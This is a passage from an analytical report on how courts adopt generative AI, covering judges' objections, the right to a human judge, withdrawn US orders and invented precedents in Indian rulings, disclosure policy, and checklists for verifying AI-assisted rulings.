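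It is unclear who persuaded Umberg. *Status of 2026 Legislation Considered by the Legislation Committee* (Jasperson, 2026) lists the council's positions up to 20 August and has no entry for SB 574, so formal opposition from the council was probably not the reason. The courts kept the power to decide what judges must disclose, but the new law forbids private arbitrators to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. If the builder and the homeowner lived in California, they would have a firmer right to know about AI in arbitration than in court.

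### Alabama: judges side with the court reporters

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court of Alabama ordered a pilot of audio recording and transcription technology in its trial courts. The state's court reporters, who produce the official record by stenography, responded with stickers for a lawyers' conference that read "No AI in my courtroom; Human Court Reporters only". Many circuit judges wore them, according to The JCR's *No AI in my courtroom* (2026). The president of the reporters' association wrote the article, so it may overstate how broad the support was.

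The reporters' position is milder than the outright refusal on the stickers. They accept AI as a supplement but object to it as a replacement. On 10 July the state's administrative director of courts, Nathan Wilson, wrote to the judges that the project was meant to relieve a shortage of reporters and was "not intended to eliminate or replace any current official court reporter". The word "current" limits the assurance to people now in these jobs, so a court could still leave a post empty when its reporter retires. The pilot stayed in place, and the judges' stickers may not have prompted the assurance, since Wilson would have had reason to reassure the reporters anyway.

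### England and Wales: support with conditions

When the government announced AI assistants for the Crown Court in June 2026, the main lawyers' bodies in England and Wales broadly supported the plan. Andrew Thomas KC, vice chair of the Criminal Bar Association, welcomed it but asked for training for judges, lawyers and investigators, and for checks on the tools' output. He also warned ministers not to waste the justice budget on technology, the Law Gazette reported. He cited the troubled introduction of the Common Platform, the criminal courts' case-management system, as a recent example.

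Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said technology could not replace funding and court staff. He also wanted a thorough evaluation of the pilot, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). Nation.Cymru's *AI court errors would be ‘too much for society to comprehend’* reports that the society called on the government to publish the results of any trials.

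David Lammy, the minister responsible, answered concerns about errors by saying "you have to pilot, you have to test". This conceded nothing new, because his ministry had already promised controlled trials in its announcement. He also did not settle the requests about money and publication. Publishing the results would be the cheapest condition to meet and would help lawyers judge whether the ministry had met the others.

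### Victoria: do judges need special guidelines?

Some courts object to new rules about AI because they think the existing ones are enough. The Supreme Court of the Australian state of Victoria told a public inquiry that it had no plans to issue AI guidelines for judges. It accepted that judges should be cautious, but expected to deal with most problems case by case, using procedural fairness and other common law principles. The Magistrates' Court agreed.

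The argument has some merit, because a judge who decides on material the parties never saw is already acting unfairly, whether or not it came from a chatbot. Principles also go out of date more slowly than a list of approved products. But courts can correct misuse case by case only if someone discovers it and brings a case. Until then, a judge has little guidance on whether she may paste a witness statement into a translation tool.

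The Law Institute of Victoria, which represents lawyers, and the Human Rights Law Centre wanted guidelines, and the state's civil and administrative tribunal was already writing its own. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* also supported guidelines, partly because public distrust of AI is high in Australia. But its formal recommendation was only that the Chief Justice "should consider" developing public guidelines, so the Supreme Court could follow it without issuing any.

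Since November 2024, guidelines in New South Wales have prohibited judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons or analyse evidence for a judgment, or even to proofread one. The Chief Justice imposed these restrictions, so no ministry had to back down.

### The European judges and the UN rapporteur

The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, adopted its Opinion No. 26, *Moving forward*, in December 2023. At the time, its members reported that AI was still at an early stage in their courts. The opinion is more welcoming than many of the later objections. It says courts should keep pace with technology, and it accepts that judges might use software that predicts an outcome or assesses a claim's merits to test their own conclusions. It does not cover AI that replaces human decisions.

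In return, the European judges want a legal basis for such tools, a role for judges in designing them, and a measured pace, because very ambitious reforms tend to fail. They also want litigants who can't use technology to keep another way to reach a court. The opinion mentions judges' eye strain and fatigue from screen work too, health concerns that hardly anyone else in this debate raises.

In spring 2025, judges' associations helped the UN rapporteur, Margaret Satterthwaite, to consult their members (International Association of Judges, *On line meetings with the UN Special Rapporteur*, 2025). In her July report, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025) states that nobody should lose access to a human judge or a human lawyer, and that predictive analytics should never be the basis for prosecuting or detaining anyone.

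For most other uses, she says judges should consult technologists, lawyers and the public before adopting a tool, and ask whether something simpler would work. She mentions Brazil, where the backlog is so large that many people think faster tools are worth the risk, and accepts that they may be right if the public gets full information about the tools.

Her ban on predictive detention conflicts with the Judicial Council of California's defence of risk scores, though perhaps less than it seems. The council values the scores because they help courts release people sooner. A court might satisfy both by using low scores to justify release but never high scores to justify jail, although in practice its judges would see the high scores too.

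Neither position binds any court, but other institutions can use them. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, for instance, cited Satterthwaite's report to support its recommendation. National judicial councils have also started to make demands. *Building technology for the Judiciary* (2026), a report that their European network, the ENCJ, put up for adoption in June, says the judiciary must fully control its own data.

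### The right to a human judge

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. Satterthwaite interprets this to mean a human tribunal. That is a natural reading, but the covenant doesn't say so explicitly, since there was little reason to specify this in 1966. The judges she consulted agreed with her for different reasons. Some said that family cases need human understanding. Others said that only a human verdict respects a defendant's dignity, or that AI cannot reason and therefore cannot give reasons for a decision.

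The argument about reasoning is the weakest of these. A losing party needs reasons she can follow and challenge on appeal, and she can do both without knowing whether the program that wrote them "really" reasons. The argument about understanding depends on how well AI performs, so better tools could undermine it. Only the argument from dignity would hold against a program that never made a mistake. Pakistan's Supreme Court made a similar point in 2025, when it linked the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened".

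The best reply is that the plans in Los Angeles and London don't remove the judge. The argument applies to them only if her role becomes a formality, which depends on how much time she has and how she works.

When software decides a dispute itself, its supporters can point to the parties' consent. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes, trained on more than 1,500 past decisions, and the parties choose whether to use it. A builder and a homeowner might well prefer a quick decision to a long wait. The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, still thinks courts should always keep humans involved.

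Satterthwaite worries that even a small claim can matter enormously to someone who depends on the money. Asking for litigants' consent would address this concern only if they had a realistic option of going to a human judge. If a human judge takes three years and the software takes three days, a litigant who needs the money for rent can't really choose the judge.

### Drafting as part of deciding

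Kralik's condition and the ban in New South Wales both rest on the idea that writing the reasons is part of making the decision. The ban on proofreading is harder to defend this way, because correcting a comma isn't part of deciding a case. But Satterthwaite warns that a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning, and a judge who accepts many small corrections at once could miss one that changes the meaning.

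The usual reply is again to compare AI tools with law clerks. Schwartz, a sitting Californian judge, notes in *Beyond chatbots* (2026) that judges work with their clerks in different ways and generally don't disclose how. This shows that the profession has never treated all drafting as deciding, but clerks' drafts may still have influenced results, because hardly anyone outside a judge's chambers could have found out.

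Kralik's phrase "essential parts" could be the basis for a compromise. In the builder's case, the software could write the history of the claim and set out the terms of the contract. The judge would write the passages on whether the roof was defective, which witness she believed and how much to take off the bill. A court could adopt this rule without giving up its drafting tool. One weakness is that the judge would write her part after reading the software's account of the facts. She could avoid this by writing her part first, which would take little extra time, since she has to write it anyway.

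The rule would save less time than full drafts would, and the saving would be smallest in contested cases, where the essential parts take up most of the judgment. Those are also the cases where critics most want a judge to do the thinking.

### Lost skills

The Consultative Council of European Judges warns that judges who leave research and the sifting of evidence to software may gradually lose the ability to do either. They would then depend on the tool, and its suggestion would become "the de facto decision". Satterthwaite adds drafting and even legal reasoning to the skills at risk.

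She also reports that judges from different legal traditions have different worries about AI. In common law countries, where courts develop the law through precedent, judges wonder whether the law would stagnate if AI tools kept drawing on past cases. In civil law countries, where codes matter more and earlier rulings usually bind less, judges fear that AI would make them follow precedents too closely, including foreign ones.

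One could reply that judges have lost skills before without much harm. Few could still find a case quickly in printed volumes, and nobody seems to miss that skill. On stagnation, the European judges themselves suggest that better search could turn up overlooked arguments, which would help the law develop.

The effect may also depend on how judges use AI. At an online discussion in June 2026, Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal for Ontario referred to studies in which people who turned to AI before trying to understand a problem understood it poorly and didn't remember the answers. People who used AI to check their own work produced better results. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) reports that he wants judges to do their own work first and then check it with AI, if they use it at all.

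None of this is direct evidence about judges, and the European opinion says only that their skills "may" decline. But the loss of skill in printed research is a poor comparison, because nobody needs that skill to check a modern database. Relying on AI drafts could weaken the skills judges need to check those drafts.

A judge with twenty years' experience will probably keep those skills for a long time, while one appointed in 2030 might never acquire them. Any harm would appear first among new judges and would not be visible in court-wide averages for years. A court could have new judges work without the drafting tool for their first year or two, but it would have to give them fewer cases during that time.

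### Money and staff

Many objectors suspect that governments want AI because it is cheaper than people. The European judges' opinion says governments should not treat technology as a way to cut court spending, since it needs updates, training and well-paid specialists for as long as it runs. Satterthwaite calls it unacceptable to replace free legal aid with cheap AI programs. The fear in Alabama is more immediate, because the jobs in question belong to people the judges work with every day.

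Klapper, who sells AI clerks, replies that hiring can't keep up with the growing number of cases and that every judge and staff attorney should have an AI clerk. His company's contract with the Los Angeles court, the largest trial court in the United States, is worth about $314,000. If a research attorney cost the court $200,000 a year (an assumed figure), that money would pay for one for about a year and a half. A pilot of this size has taken little money away from hiring.

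A better reply for Alabama is that software displaces no one if a court can't find a reporter to hire. If a court has advertised a post for a year without finding anyone, its choice may be between a machine transcript and no transcript. But the court should show that it tried to fill the post at a salary a qualified reporter would accept.

The objection becomes stronger once a court depends on the software. In its campaign against Assembly Bill 1018, the Judicial Council of California estimated that giving up its automated tools would create extra work costing between $120 million and more than $200 million a year. The council had an interest in a high figure, but the estimate still shows how hard it is for courts to give up such tools once they have built their budgets around them. A supplier that knows this can raise its price.

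Judge Schwartz says California's courts need more judges and research attorneys whatever happens with AI, and she is willing to discuss AI as well. If a justice ministry promises not to replace staff with AI, it could make that promise credible by fixing staff numbers for the length of a pilot. That would also make the pilot easier to evaluate, because a change in staffing couldn't explain the results.

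### The work of checking

Satterthwaite calls it a "myth" that checking solves the problem. With some systems, a judge can't usefully check the result because she can't look inside the algorithm to see whether biased data shaped it. With others, she can check the output only by repeating the work, so the tool saves no time.

This is largely true of summaries, but less so when the software points to something the judge can verify quickly. The ABA Journal reports that Schlegel, an appeal court judge in Louisiana, uses AI to search long case records and says it saves time because the results cite the record directly. He still advises judges to check everything, as they would with a first-year clerk. If the tool cites page 212 for the homeowner's first complaint, the judge can check that page in a minute, though she still won't know whether there was an earlier complaint on page 90.

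Some tools reduce the work of checking. Justice Fred Myers of the Ontario Superior Court would like software to check every document lawyers file through the court's website for invented citations. The court has to check those citations anyway, and the software would add no text to the case. For a court worried about workload, this seems a better first project than a drafting tool.

### The case for AI from the bench

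Several senior judges openly favour using AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in May 2026 that AI would be used in every aspect of judges' work. He expects it to deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). Whether this forecast comes true will depend on the kind of time saving that critics such as Satterthwaite doubt.

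The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, calls herself "cautiously positive". In June she told a parliamentary committee that AI might eventually predict which criminal trials will "crack", or end at the last minute, typically because the defendant pleads guilty. Experienced court staff make these predictions now. She describes AI's role as "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". That distinction works for scheduling, but Satterthwaite doubts that anyone can draw it so clearly in general. Summarising evidence can seem routine, for example, but a summary may leave out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind.

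Carr also said judges find submissions from people without lawyers more helpful when those people have used AI. Justice Joseph Kenkel of the Ontario Court of Justice has found the same, and says these litigants now understand the issues better and ask better questions. Judges elsewhere complain about the amount of AI-written material they receive. Both can be true, because AI may make each submission clearer but also lead to many more submissions.

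Schwartz's argument starts from her own workload of about 930 civil cases, for which she has a third of one research attorney's time. She estimates that a federal district judge might have 350 cases and several law clerks. If each judge worked 1,800 hours a year (an assumed figure), she would have just under two hours a year for each case and the federal judge just over five. Many cases settle without needing much of a judge's time, but the gap is still large. She expects it to grow because AI makes it cheaper for litigants to file claims and motions.

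If she is right, judges without AI will have to spend even less time on each case or let people wait longer, so refusing it won't preserve the careful judging that its critics want to protect. This is probably the strongest argument for using AI, but it supports hiring more staff just as well, and it doesn't show that any particular tool works.

There is some evidence that judges like these tools once they have tried them. Justice Jill Presser of the Ontario Superior Court cited a pilot at Quebec's Superior Court that gave judges purpose-built tools and extensive training. Of the judges who took part, 84 percent found AI compatible with their role and 89 percent wanted to keep using it. Judges who join a pilot may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Their satisfaction also doesn't show that the tools are accurate, though it suggests that most of them didn't find the tools a burden.

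Even the supporters set conditions. Presser wants courts to tell the public how they will and won't use AI. Schwartz wants courts to validate each tool for its specific task and restrict it to the case record and the relevant law. She also wants continuous evaluation and public information about what each tool can do. She believes secrecy has made people more anxious about AI than they need to be. Her conditions overlap so much with the critics' demands that one plan could satisfy most people on both sides, except those who reject AI-drafted rulings altogether.

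### When an objection changes the plan

Objections seem to have the most effect before a bill or contract is signed. SB 574 changed within days, while legislators were still working on its text. In Los Angeles, the judges at the lunch were reacting to a contract that was already in force. Even Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, learned only later that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She explained that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations.

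Judges can still help decide what to buy despite those limits. Before approaching a supplier, a court can ask its judges which tasks they would accept, and leave the price and the choice of company to its administrators. In Los Angeles, the criminal judges could then have objected to using AI on Racial Justice Act petitions before the contract made that possible. The court could also usefully have asked the public defender and the district attorney, who rarely agree but both had reservations.

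People who object after the contract is in place should ask for more than an assurance. "We have no plans to do this" covers only the present leadership's intentions, and a new presiding judge may have others. The Los Angeles court could remove criminal motions from the contract, or promise in writing not to use the tool for them without a vote of the judges who hear such cases. Either would be a small concession if the court really has no such plans.

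Judges who get no satisfactory answer can take the matter to court. In February 2025 the District Court of Warsaw referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union about Poland's system for randomly assigning cases. According to Satterthwaite, a single draw had given one judge 56 cases and others few or none, and outsiders could not find out why because the authorities had not published the source code. The system may not count as AI, but a judge who suspects that a drafting tool favours one side would face the same obstacle. A court could get an explanation faster by demanding it before accepting the software than through a lawsuit.

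## Checking, disclosing and correcting rulings made with AI

A court that has settled its judges' objections and tested its tools can still issue a ruling with an AI error in it. Before a judge signs a text that AI helped to write, somebody has to compare it with the case file and open every authority it cites. The court then has to make sure it files the checked version. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges each issued an earlier version instead.

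### Two orders withdrawn in July 2025

On 30 June 2025 the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Judge Julien Neals (2025) later explained in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administration that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. His chambers prohibited this, but he had told his staff and interns about the ban only orally. An early draft then reached the docket, the public record of the case, without the usual review, which has several stages and includes citation-checking software.

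The opinion stood for three weeks, until the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated their complaints in his questions to Judge Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that its sources did not contain. It also quoted words that were not in the cited decisions, and reported that other courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July and issued a new one on 19 August. None of the complaints concerned an invented case, so checking only that each case existed would have missed all the errors.

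A law clerk of Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise a civil rights case file and help draft a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that applies until the court can hold a fuller hearing. The court issued the order on 20 July 2025. According to MeriTalk, it named people who were not parties, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. The defendants asked for a clarification, and the court replaced the order on 23 July.

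On 1 August Wingate described the mistakes as "clerical". Reuters reported that week, in a headline Senator Grassley cites, that Wingate had refused to explain the ruling. In October he told Grassley that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

Both judges had review procedures that might well have caught the errors, but nothing prevented an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket. Neither judge explained in their letter who filed the draft or whether they had read it first, so it is hard to tell whether their new rules would prevent this from happening again.

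Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before he sees it, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. The printouts would expose an invented case or quotation. But the worst errors in his order concerned the people and statements in the case itself, and the second clerk will find such errors only by checking the draft against the case file.

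Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and added to his review process. A written ban is harder to overlook, but the intern had already broken both his policy and the law school's. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges thought the ban was the wrong lesson. Judge Goddard of California warned that students who learned to write with AI may arrive in chambers thinking it is allowed there too. Judge Rodriguez of Texas lets his staff use AI, but they must clear each new tool with him and check everything it produces in Westlaw or Lexis. Under his approach, staff have less reason to hide what they used, so the reviewer is more likely to know which drafts need extra care.

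### Invented precedents in India

In a land dispute in Vijayawada, in southern India, the court appointed a lawyer to inspect the property. The defendants asked the judge to reject the lawyer's report, alleging that the lawyer had colluded with the plaintiffs and had inspected the property without the surveyor the High Court had ordered. On 19 August 2025 the trial judge refused, citing four precedents that did not exist, including one with the year given as 1071.

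The defendants went to the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, where Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari asked the trial judge for an explanation. She answered that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the citations were genuine. She had searched for them only after his request and found nothing.

Tilhari accepted her explanation and upheld her order in January 2026. In his view, an invented citation is no reason to set aside a ruling if the judge stated and applied the law correctly. He found real precedents that supported her conclusion and noted that the defendants could still challenge the report at trial.

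The defendants appealed again, and two judges of the Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view in an interim order of 27 February, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). They wrote that a decision based on fake judgments was not an error but "a misconduct", and barred the trial court from relying on the report while the appeal was pending. They also asked the government's law officers and the Bar Council of India to take part.

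The same two judges went further on 2 July in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), another Supreme Court of India case. In August 2024 a company law tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's bank loans. The Supreme Court examined six precedents cited in the tribunal's ruling. Three did not exist, two were real but the paragraphs quoted from them were invented, and the sixth had both a wrong citation and an invented paragraph.

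The bank stated under oath that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal had repeated the whole list in September 2025 without noticing anything wrong. The Supreme Court held that a ruling that relies on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material makes no difference to the result. It set aside both rulings, the original of which was by then almost two years old, and sent the case back, asking the tribunal to decide within two weeks if possible.

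### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and occasionally if AI use was only alleged. The total therefore counts decisions, not sanctions or false citations. Many of the decisions ended in a warning, and some involved half a dozen false citations.

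Litigants and their lawyers account for nearly all the cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. About 20 involved neither, and these included experts, prosecutors and judges. The proportions had hardly changed since June, when the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put them at about 60 percent for people without lawyers and 40 percent for lawyers.

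A few more judges appear in entries that also name a lawyer. In May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment in a case that Charlotin lists under both "lawyer" and "judge". That month, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case listed under "prosecutor" and "judge", and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. These entries suggest that an invented case can pass from a lawyer's filing into a ruling. This is easier because American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order.

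Judges' errors are probably more common than the database suggests. The opponent and the judge both have a reason to look up a case that a lawyer cites. For a judge's invented citation to be recorded, someone has to notice it and usually persuade a higher court to write about it. If the judge quietly replaces the faulty order, there may be no decision that mentions AI. In both American cases and both Indian ones, one of the parties found the errors.

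The number of new cases seems to be falling, though the recent figures are incomplete. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the fourth quarter had only 117 cases, so at least 33 of those added must have been older decisions. The third-quarter figure will therefore probably rise.

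Models that invent fewer cases don't necessarily make fewer errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) refers to tests in which even the strongest models wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. These errors look like ordinary legal writing, so a judge has little reason to suspect that AI caused them.

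### Correction, appeal and annulment

The quickest remedy is for the judge to correct the ruling herself. Wingate took three days to do so, and the other side did not oppose the correction. In any legal system, a judge can usually fix a wrong name this way. If the reasoning depends on the error, however, she may have to hear the parties again or leave the matter to an appeal court.

Both American judges removed the faulty text from the public docket because they didn't want anyone to cite it, which was a real risk, especially for people without lawyers. But removal makes it harder for outsiders to see what went wrong. Grassley complained that the new CorMedix opinion never mentioned the earlier one. Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote doesn't mention errors or AI, so readers wouldn't learn from it why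 the draft mattered. It would be better to leave the old text on the docket, marked "withdrawn, do not cite" on every page, and attach a list of the corrections.

If the judge doesn't correct the error, a party can appeal, but appeals are slow and expensive. The Mumbai case shows that an appeal court can repeat an invented precedent instead of catching it. An appeal court also has to decide whether an invented citation is enough to overturn a ruling that may be right.

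Suppose the judge in the builder's case rejects the homeowner's argument that the builder sued too late, citing a precedent that doesn't exist. If real precedents lead to the same answer, the ruling stands under Tilhari's test. The builder, who did nothing wrong, keeps his money, and nobody pays for a second trial. But the homeowner gets valid reasons only on appeal, from a judge explaining why someone else's conclusion was correct, and can't know whether the first judge would have reached it without the invented case.

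The Supreme Court's rule gives him a fresh decision. It also means appeal courts don't have to guess how much an invented case influenced a judge, which research on deference suggests even the judge may not know. But the rule voids a ruling even if the false citation supported a point that nobody disputed. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 AI-drafted rulings, six false citations remained after careful checking, so up to six rulings would be void. The winner could also lose months because of the court's mistake.

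Under a less extreme rule, an invented authority would invalidate the ruling unless the party defending the ruling showed that the authority concerned a point that made no difference to the result. This rule would not automatically have saved either of the Indian rulings, since both used the false precedents to support the decision itself. Whichever rule a country chooses, the court should issue the new decision quickly and not charge the parties for it.

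Courts in some places can apply a similar remedy to the decisions of private arbitrators. According to Charlotin's database, a Québec court annulled an arbitral award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. Annulment matters more in arbitration because the parties often have no ordinary appeal.

### Discipline and the New York bill

Setting a ruling aside removes the error from the case but has no direct consequence for the judge. Grassley thinks that is unfair to lawyers, whom courts have fined and removed from cases for similar mistakes. He says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, "Apparently, some judges think accountability runs only one way." Both American judges wrote that they had dealt with the intern's or the clerk's conduct, but neither mentioned a penalty for himself.

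India's Supreme Court also treated lawyers and judges differently in July. It called citing unverified AI precedents misconduct for a lawyer but "a serious lapse" for a judge, a milder term than it had used in February. It ordered the Bar Council to work out disciplinary rules for lawyers but gave no equivalent order about judges.

A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in mid-November 2026 would count "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). Judges could still use AI. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can publicly admonish judges or remove them, would investigate how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and then decide on a sanction. The sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, says it would be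 the first such law in the country and wants to pass it in the 2027 session.

Hinchey points to mistakes by judges elsewhere, but her bill, as the newspaper describes it, would cover little of what went wrong in New Jersey and Mississippi. It applies to citations of statutes and cases that don't exist. The New Jersey opinion, in CorMedix, misquoted real cases, and many of the errors in the Mississippi order involved names and declarations. Both judges are also federal, so a state commission couldn't discipline them.

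The narrow definition does have an advantage, because anyone can verify that a case doesn't exist, whereas lawyers often disagree about what a real case means. If misdescribing a precedent were misconduct, a losing party could turn almost any disagreement with a ruling into a complaint against the judge, which would threaten her individual independence.

The threat of discipline may discourage honesty, as it may with Cyprus's binding guide. The trial judge in Vijayawada admitted what she had done, but a month after the High Court accepted her explanation, the Supreme Court used the word "misconduct", so the next judge in her position may be less open. Courts that sanction lawyers have tried to reward candour. Vaquill quotes two American appeals courts that probably would have, or might have, imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had been more open about their errors. A judicial conduct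 commission could also reward candour by closing a judge's first case with advice if the judge reported the error promptly, and reserving public sanctions for judges who conceal an error or keep signing unchecked drafts.

### Whether to tell the parties

A litigant who knows that AI wrote part of a ruling knows where to look for errors. He can check whether the summary of his argument is complete, and his lawyer can check the citations before the deadline to appeal. After an error, disclosure also helps people in other cases. If the parties in Judge Wingate's other cases had known in July that a clerk was drafting with Perplexity, they could have reread the recent orders in their own cases.

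However, courts have good reasons not to require a notice on every ruling. Neals points out that ordinary research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid, and the citation-checking software in both judges' chambers also uses it. If judges had to disclose any use of AI, most rulings would therefore carry the same notice, and readers would soon ignore it. A narrower rule would require judges to decide which uses count, and they would decide differently.

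Compulsory disclosure could even be counterproductive. Losing parties might appeal because of the notice rather than any error. To avoid such appeals, a judge might give up useful checks, such as asking a tool whether she had confused two dates, or keep using AI without disclosing it. Some judges will also ask why they should disclose an AI draft but not a law clerk's.

According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, the federal courts' interim guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom, and whether disclosure fits with confidentiality and their other duties. A law clerk can tell the judge, for example, without the judge telling the parties. In New Jersey, the intern told nobody, so a rule on public disclosure could not have helped, because the judge did not know there was any AI use to disclose.

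Courts should therefore start with an internal record. Whoever hands a draft to the judge notes which AI tool they used, for what task and in which passages, or states that they used none. Having to answer each time makes it harder to leave AI use unmentioned, although it won't stop someone who is willing to lie. The record stays with the case and is left out of the statistics that court managers see. If a party later shows a concrete error, an appeal court can ask for the record.

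If a court records AI use only internally, a party who doesn't know about the AI may never look for the error that would entitle him to see the record. A court can reduce this problem by publishing which tools its judges use and for which tasks, and by telling the parties when AI drafted the reasons or proposed the result. A hidden mistake could most easily decide the case in those two uses, and they are rare enough in most courts that parties are unlikely to dismiss the notices as routine. The court would still record spelling correction and database searches only internally.

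### Checking a single ruling

When AI has helped to research or draft a ruling, someone other than the person who used the tool should also check the result. A judge without a clerk could exchange drafts with a colleague, if confidentiality rules allow it, or at least wait until the next day to do the check.

1. **Keep drafts away from the docket.** Store them in a separate folder with "draft" on every page. The person who files the ruling should accept only a version that the judge has approved under its own number or date. This barrier was missing in New Jersey and Mississippi.
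2. **Record the AI use.** Include text copied from a party's proposed order, since the party's lawyer may have used AI as well.
3. **Compare the facts with the case file.** Find every name, date, amount and quoted statement in the original documents. In the builder's case, the checker would look up who complained about the roof and when, and would not rely on the tool's chronology.
4. **Open every cited authority.** Check that the name, reference and quoted words match. For each point that matters to the result, read enough of the judgment to see whether it supports the point, and look at how the case ended.
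5. **Check that the law is still valid.** A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision, shows whether another court has overturned it. For a statute, use the version in force at the relevant time.
6. **Look for what is missing.** List the arguments in the claim and the defence, and mark where the draft answers each one. The judge should do this herself, because she has to decide whether a short answer is enough.
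7. **Recheck the changes.** If someone asks the AI tool to shorten or polish the text after the check, compare the two versions and check every altered sentence. Then the judge signs that version and no other.

Free tools can help with part of this. CourtListener's citation lookup, for instance, searches more than 18 million citations. But Hicks notes that if a clerk pastes in a whole passage, it looks up only the first citation it finds. A clerk who didn't know this could see one genuine case and assume that the other citations were fine. Software developers can connect to a version that checks every citation in a passage.

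If there isn't time for all seven steps, the court can shorten the check for a routine order that has no disputed facts and cites no cases. It should still do the first step, which takes almost no time once the folders exist. An urgent order needs particular care with names and facts, because people may have to obey it before anyone can correct it.

### Reporting an incident

An invented citation in a signed ruling is an incident even if the ruling reached the right result. A judge or clerk who learns of one could take the following steps.

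1. **Save the evidence the same day.** Keep the ruling, the earlier drafts, the questions put to the tool and its answers, and note the version. If the court deletes usage records automatically, someone has to stop the deletion for this case.
2. **Tell all the parties.** Explain what is wrong and when they can expect a decision on the remedy. If the ruling keeps someone in jail, takes away a child or requires immediate payment, the judge should consider at once whether to suspend it. If an appeal is pending, the appeal court needs to know too.
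3. **Mark the ruling.** It stays in the record with a warning not to cite it, unless it contains confidential material.
4. **Choose the remedy.** The judge corrects a slip, and withdraws the ruling if the reasoning depended on the error. The parties should be able to comment before she issues a new one. If she feels committed to her original result, another judge should take over where the law allows it.
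5. **Look for the same fault elsewhere.** If a clerk used the same tool for 40 drafts that year, someone should check all 40, starting with those that are still open to appeal.
6. **Write a short report.** Send it to whoever approved the tool, and publish a version without the names of staff. In India's draft rules this would go into the court's AI register.
7. **Leave discipline to a separate body.** The people who look for the cause should not also decide on punishment.

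Grassley's questions to Neals make a good outline for the report. He asked which tool the staff had used and how, whether anyone had entered confidential information, who had reviewed the text, and why the review had missed each error. He also asked what the chambers had changed since. The report should also include who discovered the error and how long the ruling had been in force by then.

It should also allow for the possibility that AI was not involved, because people confuse names and copy the wrong reference too. For example, a footnote in Grassley's letter mistakenly assigns the CorMedix case to Judge Wingate.

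## Measuring whether the tools help

AI tools bring errors and hours of checking, so a court that uses them needs to know what it gains. The Mexican column in Cuarto Poder lists the figures that supporters usually cite. VICTOR, a tool at Brazil's Supreme Court, cut the first examination of an appeal from 44 minutes to 5 seconds. PretorIA, at Colombia's Constitutional Court, does in under two minutes what takes a person a day. In Shenzhen, each judge resolved 249 more cases in 2025 than in 2024. The column notes that these figures come from the courts themselves and that no independent audit has examined the quality of the rulings.

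### VICTOR: five seconds, then the usual review

Brazil's Supreme Court hears certain appeals only if the constitutional question matters beyond the parties, and it groups recurring questions into numbered themes. VICTOR, in use since 2020, turns a scanned appeal into text, separates the documents in it, finds the important ones and suggests which theme the appeal belongs to, but it doesn't draft anything. Its developers trained it on 22,000 appeals and the 27 most frequent themes.

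The five seconds is the time the program takes to run, as reported in a study of Brazilian court software by Salomão, Tauk and colleagues (2023), in *Inteligência Artificial*. They visited the courts and largely kept the wording of the courts' own answers. The origin of the 44 minutes is less clear, since their entry on VICTOR gives no time for doing the same work by hand.

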